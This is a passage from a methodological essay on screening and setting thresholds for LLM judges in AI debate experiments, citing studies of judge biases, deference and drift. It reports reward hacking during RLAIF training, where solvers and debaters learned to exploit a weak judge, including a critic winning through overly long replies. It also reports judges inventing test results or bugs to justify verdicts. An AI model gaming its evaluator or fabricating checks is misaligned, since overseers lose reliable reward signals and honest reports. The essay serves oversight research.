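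Collot and colleagues also show what Youden's J means in practice. If a share x of a model's solutions is right, the judge will approve this share of them:

approved = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

When x rises, the approval rate rises by J times as much. If one proposer's solutions are right 10 percentage points more often than another's, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both, the Qwen judge would approve the better proposer's solutions only 3.4 points more often after consultancy, but 6.2 points more often after debate. If models are trained on the verdicts, J is the share of a real improvement that would show up in the reward.

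Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to both kinds of mistake, but one may be more serious than the other. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that approving a wrong solution does more damage in training than rejecting a correct one, because approval teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejection only withholds a reward. Experimenters should therefore report sensitivity and specificity alongside any summary measure.

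None of this is a problem in a debate between two assigned answers if the experimenter mirrors every debate. The judge's accuracies in the two slots, a and b, then serve as sensitivity and specificity, so mirrored accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

### Why the best scores get worse

An experimenter who tests several judges and keeps the best is also selecting for luck. Suppose seven judges all have a true no-oracle error of 15%, and each is tested on 60 questions. The standard error of each measured rate is:

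√(0.15 × 0.85 / 60) = 4.6 points

If the judges' errors are independent, the lowest measured error among the seven will average about 9.1%, and the second lowest about 11.5%. The two judges with these scores will average about 10%, although they are actually no better than the other five.

The experimenter then gives these two judges an oracle that has no effect. On new questions the judges are no longer lucky, and their error returns to 15%. If the experimenter uses the screening result as the baseline, the oracle seems to have raised the error rate by about 5 points. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is especially dangerous in an experiment on whether limited checking harms a judge, because it looks like the harm the experimenter is testing for.

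A fixed pass mark still lets in some judges by luck. A judge with a true error of 25% has a 23% chance of scoring 20% or less on 60 questions. Judges like this that pass have an average measured error of about 18%, so their error will seem to rise by about 7 points when they are tested again. Adding a lower limit excludes some of the lucky judges, which reduces the bias on average, but judges whose true error is near either limit can still get in by chance.

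The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for ranked models that are equally good. For the seven judges, using 240 questions instead of 60 would halve the false rise to about 2.4 points, and getting it below 1 point would take about 1,400. The bias is smaller if some judges are clearly better than others, or if all of them fail on the same hard questions, because shared errors don't affect which judge comes first.

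Xu and colleagues found the same effect in 14 public rankings of language models. They estimate that luck inflated the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 software tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points, which was larger than most of the margins by which models set new records in 2025.

Selecting repeatedly on the same questions makes the problem worse. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version whenever it scored higher. When the loop reused the same 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. An experimenter who keeps revising a judge's prompt until the judge passes the screening test runs the same kind of loop by hand.

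The remedy is to use the screening results only to decide which judges to admit, then measure the baseline again on questions that played no part in the decision. The new baseline also needs enough questions. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, but a single estimate of a loop's gain was still typically off by about 6 points. In a debate experiment, it is best for each admitted judge to read every debate in the main experiment both with and without the oracle. The baseline then includes as many debates as the oracle condition, and differences in question difficulty cancel out.

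If there is no money for new debates, Xu and colleagues' correction can remove part of the upward bias in the winning judge's score, provided every judge answered the same questions. With 60 questions, a program draws 39 at random, allowing repeats, and ranks the judges on them. It records how far the winner's score on the draw exceeds that same judge's score on all 60. After thousands of draws, it averages these differences, scales the average down to allow for the smaller draws, and subtracts the result from the original winner's score. When Xu and colleagues checked top scores against tasks held back from the ranking, the correction reduced the average error from 2.4 points to 0.7. Its mathematical guarantee holds only for large numbers of questions, so with 60 a baseline from new debates is much safer.

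Regression to the mean can also make debate look helpful when an experimenter removes every question the judge got right in the no-debate baseline, to keep only those it can't answer. A judge that guesses on every question will get half of them right, and removing those leaves a set on which its recorded accuracy is zero. If it guesses again after reading a useless debate, its accuracy will be 50%, and the increase will look like an effect of the debate. The experimenter can avoid this by using one set of no-debate answers to choose the questions and a new set, from a separate run with fresh random choices, as the baseline.

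## Judge faults that the three tests do not detect

A judge can pass all three tests and still be unfit, because the tests can miss a fault that moves with an answer when the experimenter swaps the sides. Suppose a judge distrusts whichever debater sounds angry. The swap moves the anger along with the arguments, so the judge still favours the same answer and its s is zero. All its replies are readable, and its no-oracle error depends on how often the angry debater is the honest one.

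Let L be the share of debates in which the judge follows such a cue, q its accuracy in the others, and c the share of cue-driven verdicts in which the cue favours the right answer:

mirrored accuracy = (1 − L)q + Lc

With L = 0.3 and q = 0.93, accuracy is 0.86 if c is 0.7 but only 0.74 if c is 0.3. A judge screened on debates where c is 0.7 and then used on debates where c is 0.3 would therefore lose 12 points of accuracy, even though it judges the same way in both. Mirroring sets c to one half for side bias, but not for tone. To detect this kind of fault, the experimenter has to move the cue instead of the answer, by showing the judge the same debate with the cue on the honest side and then on the dishonest side.

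### Tone, citations and length

Lukassen and colleagues ran tests like this on the five 2026 language models that hardly reacted to the order of the answers. In some tests, a model had rewritten one of the two answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone without changing its conclusion. In others, one answer contained an invented citation or extra words that added nothing. The table shows how many more verdicts in 100 changed than would be expected by chance (the excess), and how often the median judge chose the answer that the benchmark counts as better.

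| Cue | Excess, five judges | No cue | Cue on worse answer | Cue on better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | 29 to 38 | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Invented citation | 9 to 32 on the worse answer, 26 to 35 on the better | 67% | 89% | 31% |
| Padding | 0 to 3 on the worse answer, 10 to 19 on the better | 97% | 98% | 85% |

The judges were less likely to choose an answer with any of the three cues, so a cue lowered accuracy only when it was on the better answer. A benchmark that put citations only on the worse answer would make this bias look like better judging, because accuracy would rise from 67% to 89%.

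The tone result probably overstates the danger for debates. Both answers in that test were correct, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. An angry rewrite may also be less clear, so a judge that switched to the other answer may have had good reason. Some of the citations were implausible, such as one that credited Nelson Mandela with a remark about a bird leaving its nest, so distrusting them may be sensible too.

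An experimenter could test a debate judge by rewriting one debater's speeches, then the other's, in a different tone while keeping every fact, and asking people whether the versions are equally clear.

### Planted rhetorical biases

Tests on pairs of short answers don't show whether an opponent's reply cancels the effect of a misleading style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 altered versions, one side's speeches targeted a known bias: attachment to the first facts heard, a preference for longer arguments, respect for jargon, or a failure to notice fallacies.

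In a preregistered test, 369 people each judged one debate. The altered style moved their choices 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant alone. People who correctly identified the biased side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

Six models also judged every debate. They named the culprit in 54% of verdicts on the unaltered debates, in 78% when the altered style supported the true accusation, and in 28% when it supported the false one. Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of the six models towards the altered side and none away from it, so these figures don't measure how susceptible models usually are. The researchers also preregistered a comparison between people and models but didn't analyse it.

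The models differed widely in how often they changed individual verdicts. Each model had 32 altered debates in which the style supported the side it had originally rejected. GPT-5.4 changed its verdict in 23 of these and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4. The way the debates were selected may exaggerate this gap, since a model that changes its verdicts easily is more likely to cause a debate to be included. Gemini never changed its verdict in two of the stories, but it was right every time in one and wrong every time in the other.

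### Deference to a critic

In experiments with a proposer and a critic, a judge can score well by copying a good critic. *When does debate help a weak judge* compares the judge's recall when the critic is right with its recall when the critic is wrong. Recall is the share of solutions deserving a given verdict that receive it. The same team's paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also reports how often judges checked claims about the code problems instead of summarising them.

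| Judge | Recall, critic right | Recall, critic wrong | Checked claims, consultancy | Checked claims, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 | 67% | 53% |

Recall was much lower for all three judges when the critic was wrong, but deference may not explain the whole gap. Critics tend to be wrong about the harder problems, and even a judge that ignored the critic would do worse on those. The researchers also warn against comparing the rows, because better critics make fewer mistakes, probably on harder problems.

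The checking rates are also uncertain. They cover only correct verdicts, and a single model, Claude Opus, labelled the transcripts. No human verified its labels. Some of the judges were from its own family, including Claude Opus 4.5, which it labelled as checking claims in 98% to 100% of correct verdicts on the logic puzzles. The researchers put more trust in large contrasts, such as gpt-oss-20B's fall from 82% to 31%, than in the individual rates.

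Qwen3.5-35B checked claims in almost every correct verdict and still had the lowest recall when the critic was wrong, so a high checking rate doesn't establish that a judge is independent. Some checks are fictitious. In one debate, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was zero. The gpt-oss judge replied with a table of tests in which the program had a special case for zero. The program had no such case, but the judge approved it with 0.99 confidence. In another debate, the proposer and critic were both right, but Qwen3.5-35B overruled them because of a bug it had made up.

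A cleaner test would give the judge the same solution twice, once with a correct critique and once with a mistaken one. Let h be how often it follows the correct critique and w how often it follows the mistaken one:

accuracy = (h + 1 − w) / 2

A judge that always follows the critic has h = w = 1 and an accuracy of 50%. A judge that ignores the critic gives the same verdict both times, so the test also detects this fault. Both verdicts are on the same solution, so its difficulty can't explain the difference between h and w. Consultancy already allows the same comparison when the consultant defends each answer in turn.

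### Prior belief

A judge may also score arguments by whether it agrees with their conclusions. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven models judge debates in which one side argued for a true claim and the other for a false one, using speeches with the same structure. On claims about harmful stereotypes, Gemma-2-9B scored the true side 2.22 points higher on average, GPT-4o-mini 2.05 and OLMo-3-7B 0.36. The effect remained after the researchers swapped the debaters' positions.

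In a related test, models rated how persuasive single arguments were on a scale from 1 to 7. The bias remained under all four prompts tested, including one that told the judge to rate the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. In the debates, asking OLMo-3-7B to explain its reasoning increased its gap from 0.36 to 2.86 points.

To separate belief from truth, Zahraei and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B on 1,002 documents praising an invented person, Soriel Anvik. Its score for the bare statement that Anvik is smart rose from 1 to 6. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. The average shifts were smaller, roughly 1 to 2 points. Because the model had no facts about Anvik to draw on, the training must have caused these shifts. The debate results come mainly from small or older models and may not hold for the strongest current ones.

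Using prior knowledge isn't always a fault. Zahraei and colleagues asked for ratings of persuasiveness or quality, but a debate judge has to choose the correct answer, and prior knowledge can help with that. However, a debate may not correct a judge's false belief, as Carro and colleagues found with Claude Sonnet 4.

Setting debates in invented countries prevents a judge from using specific knowledge, but not general expectations. A judge that has never heard of the Keth Blockade may still assume that blockades weaken economies. To test for this, the experimenter can write a second version of the world with the facts reversed, so that "weaker" becomes the right answer, and run new debates about it. A judge that relies only on its expectation will choose "weaker" in both versions and be right in one.

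### Shared family and shared errors

A judge may prefer debaters from its own model family or miss the same errors as they do, but experiments with only same-family pairs can't measure either effect. Lukassen and colleagues left out their benchmark's test of self-preference because typed decision models don't write answers that they could favour. They tested instead whether judges preferred an answer labelled with the name of a famous recent model, and none of the five 2026 language models met their threshold for bias. However, a judge could ignore the label and still favour its own family's writing style.

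To measure self-preference, an experimenter could have a Claude model and a GPT model debate, with each defending the right answer equally often, and show the same debates to a judge from each family. Suppose the Claude debater wins 58% of the time with the Claude judge and 52% with the GPT judge. The 6-point difference combines both judges' preferences and could also reflect other differences in how they evaluate arguments. A judge from a third family would help show whether one of the two is unusual.

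Judges from different model families can also share errors. Lukassen and colleagues tested five language models from four developers, and the models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts. When a cue changed one judge's verdict, it changed another's 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict stayed the same. For emotional tone, the figures were 81% and 10%. The rewrites may have made some answers worse, which would affect every judge. Even so, a panel of judges from different families might not outvote such errors.

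The researchers also cite a study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which language models graded answers against a list of criteria. On the errors that Jev, a typed decision model, made most confidently, about 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its wrong answer. Such strong agreement could also mean that the answer key contained some errors.

A model can also behave differently from the model it was built on. When a prompt said that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, while two typed decision models built on it changed 26 and 27 in 100.

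To test for shared blind spots, an experimenter could count how many of the critic's mistakes the judge repeats, then compare the number with that for a judge of similar ability from another model family.

### Change during training

A judge that passes every test at the start may fail later if the debaters learn to win its approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with the verdicts of a fixed, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. In the baseline, the judge saw only a solution. In the debate version, a critic trained alongside the solver argued against each solution in at most 150 words.

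The researchers measured agreement with the truth by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In terms of Youden's J, the share x of right solutions and the share p that the judge approves:

MCC = J × √[x(1 − x) / (p(1 − p))]

In the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy declined after an early peak. With debate, the MCC stayed high for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

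A change in the share of correct solutions is unlikely to explain the baseline's decline. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, an increase in the solver's accuracy from 65% to 75% would lower the MCC only from 0.53 to 0.52. Slower training may explain part of debate's advantage, because the researchers trained debate at a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and devoted only half of each batch to the solver. But debate also reached a higher peak, so it wasn't simply at an earlier stage of the same decline.

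In preliminary debate runs without word limits, the critic's replies grew much longer and it won on almost all prompts. Kenton and colleagues attribute these wins to the judge's preference for long replies. They think that, without limits on the debaters, training would by default lead them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues penalized padding, so an experimenter can't assume that length sways every judge in the same direction.

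The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Its MCC then fell faster during training, but letting the solver answer the critic slowed the decline. With that extra round, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's but fell at a similar rate, and the solver became almost as accurate as it did with the standard judge. A screening score from before training is therefore a poor guide to how long a judge will remain useful.

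The experimenter can set aside questions with known answers, collect new debates on them during training and repeat the screening tests. A drop in the length of the judge's replies may give an earlier warning. In the baseline, the replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as the judge's evaluations became more superficial. However, the weakened judge's replies also became shorter in every version, including the one in which an extra round helped, so shorter replies alone aren't enough reason to reject a judge.

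### Which tests should be gates

A test is suitable as a gate if failing it means that the judge isn't using the debate, and if some candidates can pass.

| Fault | Test | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or stubbornness | Right and wrong critiques of the same solution | Gate when there is one critic or consultant |
| Prior belief | The same question with the facts reversed | Gate when the experiment asks whether judges learn from debate |
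| Tone, citations, length and rhetoric | The same debate with the cue on each side in turn | Report |
| Self-preference and shared errors | The same debates shown to judges from other families | Report |
| Change during training | The screening tests, repeated on new debates | Gate at fixed points during training |

A screening test for tone might exclude every judge, since all five of the 2026 language models changed at least 29% of their verdicts. It's also unclear how a good judge should react to an angry argument or a doubtful citation. Rhetoric swayed people too, so a judge unaffected by it could be a poor substitute for a human supervisor. Reporting the size of these effects lets readers check whether the effects could explain the result, especially if the two debaters' styles differ.

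Self-preference depends on the pairing of judge and debater, so a judge that is unsuitable for one set of debaters may be acceptable for another. The experimenter can avoid the problem by choosing debaters from a different model family than the judge. If that isn't possible, the experimenter can report the results from a second judge.

The tests need to be repeated when the experimenter uses the judge's verdicts to train the debaters, choose among their speeches or revise their prompts, because all three favour whatever the judge happens to reward. Repeated tests are unnecessary if the debaters stay fixed.

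## Setting and justifying the thresholds

An experimenter can derive a screening threshold from the smallest effect the experiment has to detect and from what the judge's verdicts will be used for, instead of choosing a common round number such as 5%.

Medical researchers sometimes set limits in a similar way. Patients with lower back pain often rate their pain on a 100 mm line. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, the smallest difference that matters on this scale is 9 mm, because that is where patients begin to feel "slightly better" rather than the same.

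For a debate judge, the equivalent question is how large a fault would change the experiment's conclusion, which depends on what the verdicts are for:

- If the experiment measures a debate protocol, the judge's faults must not hide the effect or create a false one.
- If the judge stands in for people, its verdicts should resemble theirs. A judge that is far more accurate than people may be unsuitable.
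- If developers will use the verdicts as training rewards, the judge must not approve too many wrong answers, because the trained model will learn to produce more of them.

### Marks for a 4-point effect

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a limited oracle raises a judge's error rate from 15% to 19%. The three usual screening tests, for side bias, unparseable verdicts and baseline error, each need their own threshold.

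A judge with side bias s shows only a fraction 1 − 2|s| of the true effect, even when the experimenter mirrors every debate, so the experiment needs more debates to detect the effect.

| Side bias (s) | Measured effect (points) | Debates needed, relative to an unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.8 | 1.09 times |
| 0.05 | 3.6 | 1.23 times |
| 0.10 | 3.2 | 1.56 times |
| 0.15 | 2.8 | 2.04 times |

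An experimenter who can afford about a quarter more debates can set the mark at 0.05.

Unparseable verdicts widen the range of possible effects. If the valid verdicts show a rise of 4 points and the same share of verdicts is missing in both conditions, the worst-case ranges are:

| Missing in each condition | Possible effect (points) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0 to 5.0 |
| 2% | 1.9 to 5.9 |
| 4% | −0.2 to 7.8 |

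If 4% of verdicts are missing, they alone could account for the whole effect. A threshold of 2% leaves almost 2 points of the effect that missing verdicts could not explain, though chance adds further uncertainty.

The lower limit on no-oracle error depends on the share of errors an oracle is likely to correct. A judge that starts with a 5% error rate can improve by 4 points only if the oracle corrects 80% of its errors. At a 10% error rate, correcting 40% is enough. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each corrected 43% of their errors after reading debates, so 10% is a reasonable lower limit.

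An upper limit of 25% on a judge's error rate is defensible, though someone who expected the oracle to have stronger effects could choose a higher one. In the worst case, all of a judge's errors come from guessing, so a judge with a 25% error rate would be guessing in half of the debates. If the oracle can't affect those guesses, it has to raise the error rate by 8 points in the other half to produce a 4-point rise overall. At a 40% error rate, the judge would be guessing in four fifths of the debates, and the oracle would need to raise the error rate by 20 points in the remaining fifth.

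The experimenter also has to check the combined effect of the thresholds. A side bias of 0.05 reduces the 4-point effect to 3.6 points, and a 2% rate of missing verdicts could reduce it further to about 1.5. Lowering the limit on missing verdicts to 1% would leave about 2.6 points.

The thresholds can be looser when the effect is larger, especially the threshold for missing verdicts, because missing verdicts can remove a fixed number of points from the effect, whereas side bias removes a proportion of it.

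### Marks for training rewards

If the verdicts will serve as rewards, the experimenter can start from the largest acceptable share of wrong solutions among those the judge approves. Let x be the share of solutions that are right:

wrong share of approvals = (1 − x)(1 − specificity) / [x × sensitivity + (1 − x)(1 − specificity)]

In the code experiment in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 73.7% of solutions were right and Qwen3.5-35B approved 95% of those. About 19% of its approvals were wrong after consultancy and 11% after debate. A developer who would accept 15% of approvals being wrong needs a judge with a specificity of at least 53%. Qwen's specificity was 38% after consultancy and 67% after debate, so it would pass only with debate.

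The required specificity depends on how difficult the problems are. If only half of the solutions were right, the same 15% limit would require a specificity of about 83%, and Qwen would fail in both conditions.

### Three ways to apply a mark

Experimenters commonly use one of three rules to decide whether a judge meets a side-bias limit of 0.05. They can pass any judge whose bias isn't statistically significant, any judge whose estimated bias is below the limit, or only judges whose confidence interval lies wholly between −0.05 and 0.05. This table applies all three rules to four invented judges.

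| Mirrored pairs | Flips towards A / B | s | p | 90% interval | Not significant | Estimate below limit | Interval inside limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 / 1 | 0.075 | .38 | −0.01 to 0.16 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 40 | 5 / 3 | 0.025 | .73 | −0.03 to 0.08 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 200 | 11 / 9 | 0.005 | .82 | −0.01 to 0.02 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2,000 | 120 / 80 | 0.010 | .006 | 0.004 to 0.016 | Fail | Pass | Pass |

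Under the significance rule, an experimenter could make a judge more likely to pass by testing it on fewer debates. The rule passes the judge tested on 20 pairs, whose bias could be as large as 0.16, but fails the judge tested on 2,000 pairs, whose bias is almost certainly below 0.02.

The rule based on the estimate does not account for uncertainty. It passes the judge with 40 pairs, although that judge's true bias could easily exceed 0.05. A judge whose true bias is exactly at the limit has about an even chance of passing, however many debates it judges.

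Only the interval rule requires evidence that the bias is small. Statisticians call this approach equivalence testing. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) traces it to drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The researcher runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out effects above the upper limit and one to rule out those below the lower limit. If each test has a 5% error rate, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between the limits.

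Researchers often rely on the significance rule without noticing. Lakens found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and in almost all of them the conclusion was based on a nonsignificant result.

For unparseable verdicts, only the upper limit matters, so one test is enough. No-oracle error must be tested against both a lower and an upper limit, and its interval must lie between 10% and 25%.

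When there is no theoretical or practical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough data to detect. This is a poor way to screen judges, because a smaller study would tolerate more bias. With 20 mirrored pairs and a judge that flips 10% of them, the margin would be about 0.12, enough bias to hide almost a quarter of the main effect. If the experimenter can't collect enough data to test for the bias that matters, it's better to call the test inconclusive.

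### Proving bias and proving its absence

Lukassen and colleagues used a margin for the opposite purpose, to favor the judge when the evidence is uncertain. They counted a bias only if the whole 95% interval for the excess lay above 0.05.

The margin made a large difference. The eight typed decision models each took 11 tests in which a cue should not have affected the verdict, giving 88 results.

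| Rule | Results that count as bias (of 88) | Models with a position bias (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant | 81 | 8 |
| Interval above 0.02 | 65 | 8 |
| Interval above 0.05 | 43 | 8 |
| Interval above 0.10 | 30 | 5 |

Some findings hardly depended on the choice. All eight models were biased by emotional tone at every margin.

This rule suits a study that is meant to avoid reporting biases a judge doesn't have, but it would be lenient for screening judges. Solar Decide had the fewest proven biases of the eight models, with three in 12 tests. However, it also changed about one in ten verdicts when given the same prompt again, on the benchmark's set of user questions. This noise widened its intervals so much that seven other tests were unclear, and only two showed that it wasn't biased. Failing judges only for proven bias would therefore have favoured Solar because its verdicts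 were inconsistent.

The experimenter should admit a judge only if the upper end of the interval is below the margin. None of the five language models from 2026 had a proven position bias, but only Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly passes this test at a margin of 0.05. The interval for GPT-6.1 Sol ends at about 0.05, and the intervals for the other three extend further. At a margin of 0.02, none of the five passes.

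A margin of 0.05 is also roughly twice as strict when applied to the excess as when applied to the side bias, s. The excess measures changed verdicts, while s is at most half the share of verdicts that order changes, so an excess of 0.05 corresponds to a side bias of about 0.025 or less.

### How many verdicts a gate needs

A judge that gives no unparseable verdicts in a short test may still give some later. If its true rate is m, the chance of seeing none in n independent verdicts is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval:

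upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Missing data as data* calls the approximation the rule of three and credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The experimenter needs about 150 verdicts without a failure to show that m is below 2%, and about 300 to show that it is below 1%.

Many good judges would fail a test that allows no failures in 150 verdicts. A judge with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 47% chance of passing. Allowing up to two failures in about 315 verdicts sets the same 2% limit and raises that judge's chance of passing to 79%.

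For side bias, the number of readings depends on whether the experimenter mirrors the debates. Suppose the judge is truly unbiased, and the experimenter wants a 90% chance of showing that s lies within 0.05 of zero. Following the approximation in Lakens:

n = 10.8 × variance / 0.05²

The factor 10.8 is (1.645 + 1.645)², which combines the 5% error rate of each one-sided test with the 90% chance of success. If the judge reads a different debate each time, an unbiased judge chooses A half the time, so the variance is 0.25. The test then needs about 1,080 judgments.

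With mirrored pairs, the variance is a quarter of the flip rate. If the judge flips 10% of pairs, the variance is 0.025 and the test needs about 108 pairs, or 216 readings. Mirroring saves so many readings because most verdicts depend on the arguments, whose effect cancels within a pair.

These numbers are minimums. Testing a judge that flips 30% of pairs takes about 325 pairs. If the judge flips 10% but has a small true bias of 0.02, the test needs about 235, because the bias is closer to the limit. An experimenter who tests 108 pairs will also see only about 11 flips, too few for the approximation to be accurate, so it's sensible to add some more pairs.

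### A jury chosen after six debates

Prasad and Nguyen (2025) chose their judges using a much smaller test in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. They ran 60 debates on policy questions between ten language models, mainly to study how confident the debaters were of winning. To decide the winners, they tried out candidate judges on six sample debates, then formed a jury from two copies each of QwQ-32B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek Chat.

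The jury was unreliable. Its six members were unanimous in only 38.3% of the debates, and the side opposing the motion won 71.7%. The debaters wrote their speeches in each round without seeing each other's, so the opposing side didn't benefit from having the last word. The jury might have been biased, or the motions might have been easier to oppose. Without expert verdicts on the main debates, Prasad and Nguyen couldn't tell which, and they didn't rely on the jury for their main findings.

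Six debates were too few to rule out even very common faults. A judge that had handled all six correctly could still have failed in up to 39% of later ones, according to the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/6). The rule of three is unsuitable for such a small sample, since *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for more than 30 observations.

The sample was also unlikely to reveal a preference for one side. If the opposing side had a 71.7% chance of winning each debate, it would win four or fewer of the six more than half the time. Even five wins out of six would not be significant (p = .22).

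A larger test needn't have cost much, since Prasad and Nguyen spent $13 on access to the models. Expert verdicts would have been expensive, but an experimenter doesn't need them to count unparseable verdicts or to measure how often a judge picks a different winner when the two sides swap places.

### A precedent for replacing human judges

The natural comparison for a judge that stands in for people is another person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test of whether a model can replace human annotators, the people who label or grade data. The test has a fixed pass mark and doesn't require an answer key.

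At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, for each item, whether that person or the model agrees better with the others. The model wins against that person if a statistical test shows that:

share of items where the person does better − share where the model does better < ε

Because the model is cheaper than a person, the margin ε allows it to be slightly worse. The researcher repeats the test for each person, corrects for the number of tests, and passes the model if it wins against at least half of the people.

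Suppose the person does better on 15 of 100 items, the model does better on 10, and they tie on the rest. The difference is 5 points, with a standard error of about 5. The model wins with ε = 0.2 (p is about .002) but not with ε = 0.1 (p is about .16).

Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost more to replace and their labels are more reliable. When they varied ε across ten datasets, nearly every model failed below 0.05 and passed above 0.3.

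In the test most like judging a debate, experts compared two conversations between a user and a chatbot. None of the six models passed, even with a margin of 0.2. GPT-4o agreed with the experts' majority verdict 68% of the time, but the researchers couldn't show that it was an adequate replacement for any of the three experts.

The test is a useful model for debate experiments because it states a margin and accepts a judge only when the evidence shows that the judge meets it. Its margins are less suitable because they depend on the price of human labour, whereas a debate experimenter needs to know how a difference between the judge and people would affect the result. Setting margins by the price of labour also makes them most lenient where people are most skilled.

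The test in *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much the agreement between the labels falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. The researchers chose this limit by simulating annotators with known error rates and checking how often the test wrongly passed or failed them. With 200 items, it passed 98% of the simulated models that were more accurate than the humans and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it still passed 88% of the more accurate models.

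In tests on real data, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs. None passed on a dataset about persuasion, where the three human labels for each item had an agreement score of 0.31 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Replacing one human label with a model's lowered the score to 0.18 at best.

The 10% rule becomes too lenient when human agreement is low. The margin grows from 0.04 when agreement is 0.6 to 0.09 when agreement is 0.1, at which point a model could reduce agreement almost to zero and still pass. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

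The paper's main test also passes models that agree with people better than people agree with each other, which suits someone who wants accurate labels. Its equivalence version is a better choice for an experimenter who wants a judge with human weaknesses, because it also fails a model that raises agreement by more than the margin.

### Wrong admissions and wrong exclusions

If an experimenter admits an unsuitable judge, the experiment's result may be wrong and the money spent on the debates wasted. Excluding a good judge usually does less harm, because another model can often replace it. The experimenter should therefore set a stricter limit on the chance of wrong admission. The sample sizes above do this by allowing a 5% chance of admitting a judge at the limit and a 10% chance of excluding an unbiased one.

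The chance of passing a biased judge grows with the number of candidates. If seven judges all have a bias exactly at the threshold, the chance that at least one passes is about 30%. Using a 99% one-sided confidence limit instead of a 95% one would reduce this to about 7%, but the test would need more debates.

Requiring a judge to pass several tests doesn't increase the risk of a wrong admission, because a judge that is inadequate on one measure must still pass the test of that measure. It does exclude more good judges: one with a 90% chance of passing each of three independent tests has only a 73% chance of passing all three. Raising this to 90% requires a chance of about 96.5% on each test, so the test for side bias would need about 141 mirrored pairs instead of 108.

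Wrong exclusions are more serious if they affect only one kind of judge. Strict thresholds might exclude all the small open models, for instance, and the experiment would then show only how debate affects more capable ones.

### Fixing the marks and checking their influence

Preregistering the experiment, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data, assures readers that the experimenter fixed the thresholds in advance. The plan should include each threshold and the reason for it, the rule for applying it, the number of debates, and what will happen if no judge passes.

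The plan should also cover unclear results, where the interval extends across the limit. The simplest solution is to treat them as failures. If the experimenter wants to test a judge with an unclear result on more debates, the plan has to limit the number of attempts, since each gives an unsuitable judge another chance to pass. With two attempts, allowing a 2.5% error rate at each keeps the total error rate at or below 5%.

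The debates used for screening must be separate from those used to improve the judge's prompt. Omar and colleagues found that 35% of combinations passed with the standard prompt, and 47% passed when they counted the best of up to five prompting methods for each model. Some models may need a different prompt, but others may have passed because they had more attempts. An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by choosing the prompt on one set of debates and applying the gate to another.

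Even a well-justified threshold involves some judgment, so the experimenter should repeat the main analysis with a stricter and a looser one, such as 0.02 and 0.10 for a side-bias limit of 0.05. The stricter threshold costs nothing extra to check if the screening sample is large enough, because it only removes judges. The looser threshold requires running the main experiment with judges that narrowly failed screening, and the plan can reserve money for this. If debate appears to help under one threshold and hurt under another, the experimenter should report both results and name the judges responsible for the change.

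## Excluding, repairing or correcting a judge that fails

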